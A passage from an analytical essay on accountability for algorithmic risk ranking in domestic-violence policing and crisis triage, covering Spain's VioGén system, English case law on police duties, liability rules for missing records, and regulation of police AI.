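Since 2007, current or former partners have killed at least 247 women whom VioGén had assessed. The ministry would not disclose the women's scores, but The New York Times found scores for 98 of them in judicial reports, and 55 had been rated at negligible or low risk. About 83% of all active cases are rated at those levels, so this alone does not show that the ranking is useless. The other 17% of cases accounted for 44% of these 98 killings, so women with higher ratings were roughly four times as likely to be killed, even with more protection. The comparison is rough because the cases and the killings come from different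 years. Still, it suggests that a ranking can be informative even when most of the deaths occur among the people it ranks low.

The ministry objects that some of the killings happened more than a year after the first assessment or were committed by a different partner. It also says that repeat attacks have fallen from 40% of cases to 15%, though better policing and new laws could explain part of that fall. The effects are hard to separate because leaving a control group of women unassessed would be unethical.

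Repeat attacks are much more common than killings, so they are a better test of the risk ratings. About 14% of women rated at low risk later reported further harm. So did about 8% of those rated at "negligible" risk, which seems too high for that label.

### An audit without access

Eticas approached the ministry in 2018 and got a meeting only after a member of parliament intervened. It offered a free, confidential audit, which never took place. Eticas then did an external audit, using court records of killings and interviews with 31 women and seven lawyers.

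Partners killed 475 women between 2009 and 2019 in the regions VioGén covers, and only 126 of the women had reported the man beforehand. Even accurate risk scores could not have helped the other 349. Eticas counted a reported case as missed if the woman had no police protection when she died. This measures what the police and courts did, which may differ from what VioGén recommended, and Eticas had no scores to compare with their decisions.

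Eleven of the 31 women Eticas interviewed did not know their risk level because officers had not told them, a failure that can be established without access to the formula. More than 80% of the women described problems with the questionnaire, often because they had to answer it just after an attack, and one had an anxiety attack and went to hospital. Eticas found the women through a network of survivors, so these proportions may not hold for victims generally.

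*The External Audit of the VioGen System*, Eticas' summary of its audit, recommends that officers justify each score in writing and that the ministry regularly ask victims for feedback. The experience of Luz, a woman from southern Spain, suggests what victims might contribute. She told The New York Times that she was repeatedly rated low because she was too frightened and ashamed to tell the police everything. Her rating rose to extreme after a specialist lawyer helped her.

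### The 2025 protocol

The government announced an overhaul in January 2025, after officials faced questions about the system's effectiveness, according to The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). The new protocol, in effect since 30 June 2025, abolishes the "not appreciated" level, which contained 45% of active cases in 2021, and leaves four levels from low to extreme. The ministry admits that the old label was hard to reconcile with the serious attacks that sometimes followed. Moving women from "not appreciated" to "low" will protect them only if they also get more help.

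Other changes make decisions easier to check. The judge and the prosecutor receive every answer, including the "don't knows", and the resulting risk level. A judge can then see that an officer left ten questions unanswered, which a "low" rating alone would not show. Officers must finish a first assessment before the woman leaves the station and have up to 72 hours to improve it. They must also explain the protective measures to her clearly.

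According to the protocol, VioGén does not use machine learning, its cut-offs do not change automatically, and the officer is responsible for the final decision. The ministry might use this description to argue that VioGén, like Crisis Text Line's old word list, falls outside the EU's AI Act. If it succeeded, women scored by VioGén would have no right to an explanation under Article 86.

It is too early to say whether the new version works better. InSpain.news' *Quesada killing puts VioGén ‘low risk’ rating under scrutiny* (2026) reports that a killing in January 2026 drew attention to another low rating. The authorities had not yet confirmed the killing as gender violence when InSpain.news' *Spain gender violence deaths* (2026) appeared. The ministry could provide much better evidence by publishing the rate of repeat attacks at each risk level before and after June 2025.

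### *Michael* and the downgraded call

The leading English case on a victim whose call police gave too low a priority involved no software. In August 2009 Joanna Michael called 999 from her home in Cardiff, five or six minutes by car from the nearest police station. Her former partner had attacked her and said he would come back and kill her. A phone mast routed the call to the neighbouring force, Gwent Police, which graded it for an immediate response. But the call handler, who later said she had heard "hit" rather than "kill", left the threat to kill out of her summary to South Wales Police, which downgraded the call to a response within an hour. Michael rang again 14 minutes after her first call, and the handler heard her scream. Officers arrived eight minutes later and found her dead.

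In *Michael v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2015), the Supreme Court held by five to two that Joanna Michael's family could not sue the police for negligence. English law does not generally make people liable for failing to prevent harm caused by someone else, and the majority saw no reason to treat the police differently. The call handler had not promised that help would arrive by a particular time. Lady Hale and Lord Kerr dissented and would have recognised a duty to someone the police knew, or should have known, was in imminent danger.

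A family would probably face the same obstacle if software had downgraded the call. That changes if the organisation makes a promise. In *Kent v Griffiths* (2000), the London Ambulance Service had accepted an emergency call and said that an ambulance was on its way. The Court of Appeal held it liable for an unexplained delay, partly because the patient's family would otherwise have driven her to hospital. A crisis line that tells a texter "a counsellor will answer within five minutes" may be taking on a similar duty. It would be better for lines to describe waiting times as estimates than to hide them.

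The Supreme Court did let Michael's family pursue a claim under the right to life in Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The family had to show that the police knew, or should have known, of a real and immediate risk to her life and failed to take reasonable steps within their powers. The family could argue this from the recording of her call, without an explanation of why the call was given the lower grade.

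Software makes it less clear what the police "should have known". Suppose a woman texts "he's outside with a knife" and the software puts her message at the bottom of the queue, so nobody reads it for an hour. A court could reasonably hold that the police should have known what was in a message they had received. The case against the police would be even stronger if the software had given the message a high score and nobody had acted on it. It would be weaker if the message was ambiguous and only a much better model would have recognised the danger.

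A human rights claim has other limits. The family normally has one year to bring it, the risk must be real and immediate, and compensation is often lower than in negligence. It also can't be brought against most charities, because they are not public authorities. But the test for causation is easier to meet. In *Sarjantson v Chief Constable of Humberside Police* (2013), which also concerned a slow response to a 999 call, the Court of Appeal held that the police could be liable even if a faster response would have made no difference, because that question affected only the remedy.

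Victims of serious violence may also have a claim if the police fail to investigate it properly. In *Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis v DSD* (2018), two women attacked by the taxi driver John Worboys kept their awards of £22,250 and £19,000 for serious failings in the investigation. The ruling rests on the prohibition of inhuman treatment, so a burglary victim could not use it.

### What victims can obtain without a full explanation

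The table shows the main routes in England and Wales. Each can produce a result even if nobody can explain the model.

| Route | What it can achieve | What it needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Review of a closed case | A fresh human decision | The original report and evidence |
| Police complaint | An apology, further action or misconduct proceedings | How officers handled the case |
| Inquest | Findings about a death and a warning to prevent others | What happened and which safeguards failed |
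| Human rights claim | A declaration or compensation | What the police knew, and when |

A review is most useful when the case can still be solved, but the police's national Victims' Right to Review scheme covers only decisions not to prosecute a suspect whom the police have identified and interviewed. If software closes a case because the victim could not name a suspect, the scheme does not apply and the victim has to make a complaint instead.

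Extending the scheme would take little staff time. In the first six months of 2018, EBIT left about 4,500 cases unallocated. If 5% of those victims had asked for a review and each review had taken 20 minutes (invented figures), Kent would have needed about 75 hours. The reviewer should read the victim's own words before seeing the score. Rerunning the software on the same answers would only produce the same result.

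An inquest has stronger powers to find out what happened, because a coroner can require witnesses and documents. A police force or charity could not simply refuse to produce its log. If the state may have failed to protect someone's life, the inquest has to examine the wider circumstances of the death. The coroner could ask whether the force had tested the software on calls like this one and whether a supervisor checked long waits. A coroner who sees a risk of further deaths must send a report to whoever can reduce it, and the recipient has 56 days to reply. But a coroner cannot award compensation, decide civil liability or force an organisation to switch off its software.

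Complaints work less well when the fault lies in a policy. If an officer followed the software's recommendation as the force had instructed, an investigator may find that the officer did nothing wrong. The victim then needs the force to answer for the instruction. Victims usually complain to the force first, though the Independent Office for Police Conduct, which investigates the most serious complaints, can recommend changes.

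Spanish law is more generous about compensation. People can claim for harm caused by the operation of a public service without proving that a particular official was at fault. In 2020 González Escarraman's family won a verdict against the state for failing to assess her risk adequately and protect her, and the court did not have to decide whether the software or the officer who used it was to blame.

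### When the records are missing

These remedies depend on records, and the organisation that made the mistake usually holds them. One proposal would shift the burden of proof, so that an organisation without records has to show that its ranking did not cause the harm. A stronger one is strict liability, which would make the organisation pay whether or not it was careless.

In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company* (2010), a ship's employee said that noise at work had damaged his hearing, but his employer had never taken the noise measurements it should have. The English Court of Appeal held that an employer whose own breach leaves a gap in the evidence risks having the court decide the disputed facts against it. A judge could treat a police force the same way if it failed to keep a log that the law required.

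In 2022 the European Commission proposed a broader rule, the AI Liability Directive, under which courts could presume fault if a defendant ignored an order to disclose evidence about a high-risk system. The Commission abandoned the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The revised Product Liability Directive passed, and it covers software that suppliers put on the market after 9 December 2026. It requires courts to presume that a product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to. But this directive targets manufacturers, so it would help a victim more against the supplier of a ranking system than against the police force that used it.

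Suppose 100 people who text a crisis line die after long waits. A prompt answer would have saved 30 of them, but the records are too poor to show which 30. Under the ordinary civil standard, each family has to prove that a prompt answer would probably have saved their relative. The chance for each relative was only 30%, so all 100 claims fail. Under strict liability, the crisis line would have to compensate all 100 families, including 70 whose relatives it could not have saved. Paying each family 30% of the full amount would make the total correct, but somebody would have to estimate the 30%, and English courts rejected this approach for a delayed cancer diagnosis in *Gregg v Scott* (2005).

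Strict liability for every low ranking could also make triage worse. A crisis line that risked a claim whenever it ranked someone low would have an incentive to rate everyone as high-risk, and it would then be serving people in order of arrival. It might also have to pay compensation out of the money for counsellors. In *Michael*, the majority worried about a similar effect on police budgets.

Basing liability on missing records creates better incentives, because an organisation can cheaply avoid it by keeping them. But a crisis line should not be penalised for deleting messages at a texter's request or under a reasonable retention policy, and a line whose staff rank people by instinct should not escape liability because it never kept a log. A sensible rule would shift the burden of proof to the organisation only if the law or its own policy required the record, it has no good excuse for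 the loss, and the family can show that a low ranking plausibly contributed to the harm.

### Who oversees a crisis charity

Crisis charities face less scrutiny of their queues than the police do. In the United States, a charity answers to its board, the tax authorities and its state's attorney general, who mainly oversee its governance and spending. In England and Wales, the Charity Commission has a similar role, and the Information Commissioner's Office can examine how a charity uses personal data. None of these bodies routinely checks whether people in danger wait too long.

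Public pressure can work faster than regulators. In January 2022 Politico reported that Crisis Text Line was sharing anonymised conversation data with Loris, a company it had founded to sell customer service software. The charity ended the arrangement within days, before any regulator had ordered it to. But this depended on a journalist finding a practice that the public could easily understand, and a triage model's slightly higher miss rate for teenagers would be much harder to report.

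The federal government has more influence over the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, a network of more than 200 crisis centres that it helps to fund. SAMHSA, an agency of the health department, oversees the network, and a non-profit administers it. *Suicide Prevention* (July 2026), a report by Congress's auditor, GAO, examines how the network directs contacts to centres, how SAMHSA measures and assesses its capacity, and what difficulties states face. The report does not examine AI. The routing it describes depends on a person's location, the service they choose and how long they have waited, not on a risk score.

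SAMHSA's main measures are the number of contacts, the share that counsellors answer and the average time to answer. These measures are useful for spotting staff shortages. Between July 2022 and September 2025, the monthly average time to answer a text ranged from 44 seconds to more than 12 minutes. In September 2025, local centres answered about 6% of texts in one state and 95% in another.

But the averages cannot show whether a ranking works. In a hypothetical queue where ten people in danger wait 12 minutes each and 90 others wait two, the average is three minutes, the same as if everyone had waited three. As a condition of funding, SAMHSA could require any centre that uses software to order its queue to report waiting times by the level of risk that counsellors later found. SAMHSA would not need access to the model. The requirement would not cover independent lines that take no federal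 money, but their donors could ask for the same figures.

### What New Orleans told the public

The public has to know that a system exists before it can oversee it. In 2026 the OECD's incident monitor carried an AI-written summary titled *New Orleans Used AI to Answer 911 Calls Without Public Disclosure*. The title is wrong, because the city's emergency call agency (OPCD) had announced the tool in a June 2023 press release, *Orleans Parish Communication District to be the First to Implement Carbyne's New Call Triage technology*, before putting it into use that autumn.

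The tool is also narrower than the headlines suggested. OPCD's *No, New Orleans 911 is NOT replacing humans with AI* (2026) explains that the tool answers only when every operator is busy and the call comes from within 200 metres of a car crash already reported. It asks whether the caller is ringing about that crash. Callers who say anything except "yes" return to the queue for a human. Those who say "yes" hear that the agency knows about the crash and that they should stay on the line if they were involved or have more information.

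This design is fairly safe, because a caller who is misunderstood usually reaches a human. The main danger is that someone calling about a second crash nearby will say "yes" and hang up. The agency keeps recordings, so an auditor could check a sample of those calls for separate incidents, but its own compliance team currently does the auditing. Fox News points out that the supplier, Carbyne, is the source of the published benefits, such as answering distressed callers up to 40 seconds faster on average.

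A press release is still a weak form of notice, because few callers will have read one from three years earlier. Even the agency's own accounts differ on when it began using the tool. Its director wrote in August 2026 that it had used the tool for "the past two years" (Fasold, in *OPCD responds to article on use of AI*), while the agency's longer statement gives a starting date nearly three years earlier. An entry in a public register with a start date, a purpose and the latest audit results would have settled most of this argument. The recorded voice could also take about two seconds to tell callers that it is software.

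### Registers, impact assessments and local approval

Britain has such a register, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. According to Jorgensen and colleagues, it became compulsory for central government departments in December 2024, but not for police forces. The EU's AI Act requires many public bodies to register their high-risk systems, but entries for law enforcement go into a section that only the European Commission and national authorities can read. Police have a reason to keep some operational details secret, but that does not justify hiding the fact that a force scores victims, or the name of the person responsible.

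A register mainly helps journalists, researchers and lawyers. A burglary victim is unlikely to search it, so the letter closing her case should also mention the software and explain how to ask for a review.

An organisation carries out an impact assessment before it starts using a system, to identify who could suffer harm. For most high-risk uses, Article 27 of the AI Act will require one from public bodies and from private organisations that provide public services. It must cover the groups affected, the risks to them, human oversight and arrangements for complaints. The organisation that wants the system also writes the assessment, which is its weakness. In *Bridges*, South Wales Police wrote the deficient assessment, and the ruling came three years after the force first used the cameras.

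Some American cities let elected politicians reject surveillance technology before the police use it. Since 2018, Oakland, California, has required city departments, including the police, to get the council's approval before using such technology. Departments must first publish an impact report, and must then report on the technology every year. Residents can therefore object before the city spends money. But "surveillance technology" may not include software that closes burglary cases or reorders a queue. A council can also approve a system that most residents like but that works badly for a minority, so cities still need to test for errors in each group.

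### What a mixed group accepted

Jorgensen and colleagues asked workshop participants to rate 13 uses of police AI, including software like EBIT, as low, medium or unacceptable risk. The 15 police officers and staff, 11 community representatives and four academics worked in small groups and paid particular attention to racial bias. The method is meant for use before a force adopts a system.

All four groups that rated software predicting reoffending called it unacceptable. They objected to the idea itself and doubted that it would prevent crime. For tools that predict who will become a victim, such as VioGén, two groups called the risk unacceptable and three called it medium, provided that officers used the tool as one source among several and remained accountable. All three ratings for live facial recognition were medium, with conditions such as limiting it to serious crime and being open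 about who is on the watchlist.

Participants discussed much more than race. They wanted to know whether a tool worked, whether it brought a real benefit and who would receive that benefit. Many of their questions need no technical knowledge, which is a reason to consult such groups early. The paper says that participants rejected three uses outright, but the published ratings are unanimous on only one of them.

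The results do not represent public opinion. Most participants came through networks already working on race and policing, and one noted the absence of young people. Every group considered the uses in the same order and judged types of software rather than products with known error rates. A group that had seen VioGén's rates of repeat attacks might have been more supportive or more critical.

### Rules that police write for themselves

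London Assembly member Marina Ahmad has published a report on AI in the Metropolitan Police. According to LBC's *Junior police officers told to 'do their own legwork' instead of relying on AI*, she credited the force with substantial internal rules but pointed out that it can relax them whenever it likes. Outside bodies can examine its systems and make recommendations, but can rarely stop anything. She called for legislation and an independent regulator.

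Voluntary restraint sometimes works. Jorgensen and colleagues report that Essex Police paused live facial recognition in March 2026 after a study the force had commissioned found that the technology performed differently for Black people. But the force chose to commission the study and could have kept using the technology despite the findings. Courts are a limited substitute for a regulator. In April 2026 the High Court dismissed a challenge to the Metropolitan Police's revised facial recognition policy, finding that it constrained officers enough to be lawful. A judge can rule on that question without deciding whether the software is good enough, or whether it will still be good enough after the next update.

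The government has been considering a narrower law than the one Ahmad wants. In December 2025 the Home Office opened a consultation on a legal framework for police use of facial recognition and similar technologies, including a new oversight body. Such a law would help people whom facial recognition misidentifies, but it might do nothing for victims whose cases police close because of a solvability score or callers whom software ranks too low, because those tools don't use biometric data.

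A regulator for police AI would need the power to obtain test results, order an independent audit and suspend a system. It would also need technical staff and a duty to hear from victims as well as suspects. A regulator that heard only from wrongly arrested people might raise every threshold and never learn about the offenders the police missed as a result.

### Whether police may use what nobody can audit

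The campaign group Liberty proposes the rule "If you can't audit it, you can't use it." Its *Demand Limits on Police AI* would require every police AI system to produce a clear, traceable record of how decisions were reached. Liberty also wants independent testing before deployment, a named person responsible for every AI-assisted decision, and a right for people to know about such decisions and challenge them.

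The rule's effect depends on what "how decisions were reached" means. If it means following the calculation from input to score, the rule would allow VioGén but ban every neural network, even one that identifies more texters in danger. A neural network could comply if the phrase means recording the input, version, score and human decision. This second reading is better, because being able to read VioGén's formula did not protect Lobna Hemid, and police can test a neural network thoroughly without being able to follow its calculation.

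The strongest objection to any such rule is that people also come to harm while an organisation waits to deploy a system. Crisis Text Line's learned model cut the median wait for high-risk texters by five minutes. If a similar line with ten high-risk texters a day (an invented number) delayed launching such a model by six months, about 1,800 people in danger would typically wait five minutes longer. Some of them might die as a result, though nobody knows how many.

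Waiting to adopt an AI system also leaves the old method in place, and that method may never have been audited. Many British forces assess domestic abuse with a checklist called DASH, which predicts further violence poorly. The College of Policing recommended a better one, DARA, in 2022, but 20 of 39 forces were still using DASH in August 2025, according to Jorgensen and colleagues. Both are questionnaires, so fear of opaque software cannot explain the delay. A rule that required evidence only for AI tools would allow forces to keep using weak checklists like DASH.

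This objection is stronger against long delays than against auditing. Logging can begin on the first day, and a busy crisis line could run its software silently for three months to measure its errors. The argument for waiting is stronger when there is no agreed way to measure mistakes, as with the free-text assessments that Relins and Birks's proposed pause on general-purpose models would cover.

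A regulator could license a system for a limited time and purpose instead of banning it or leaving its use unrestricted. For six months, a police force might use a new victim-risk score only to give women extra protection, while officers assessed everyone else as before. This resembles VioGén's rule that officers can raise a risk level but not lower it. It works only if the force adds staff, since otherwise the extra protection is taken from other people. The licence would lapse unless the force published its results for each group and showed that it had reviewed a random sample of low scores.

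A licence can lapse only if the organisation can manage without the software. Ahmad recommends that the Metropolitan Police have a tested fallback for every AI system it relies on, mainly in case of a cyberattack, and that new officers keep doing some of the work by hand. These measures would also make it practical for a regulator to switch a system off. If no one in a control room remembers how to grade a call without the score, suspending the software could endanger more callers than leaving it on.
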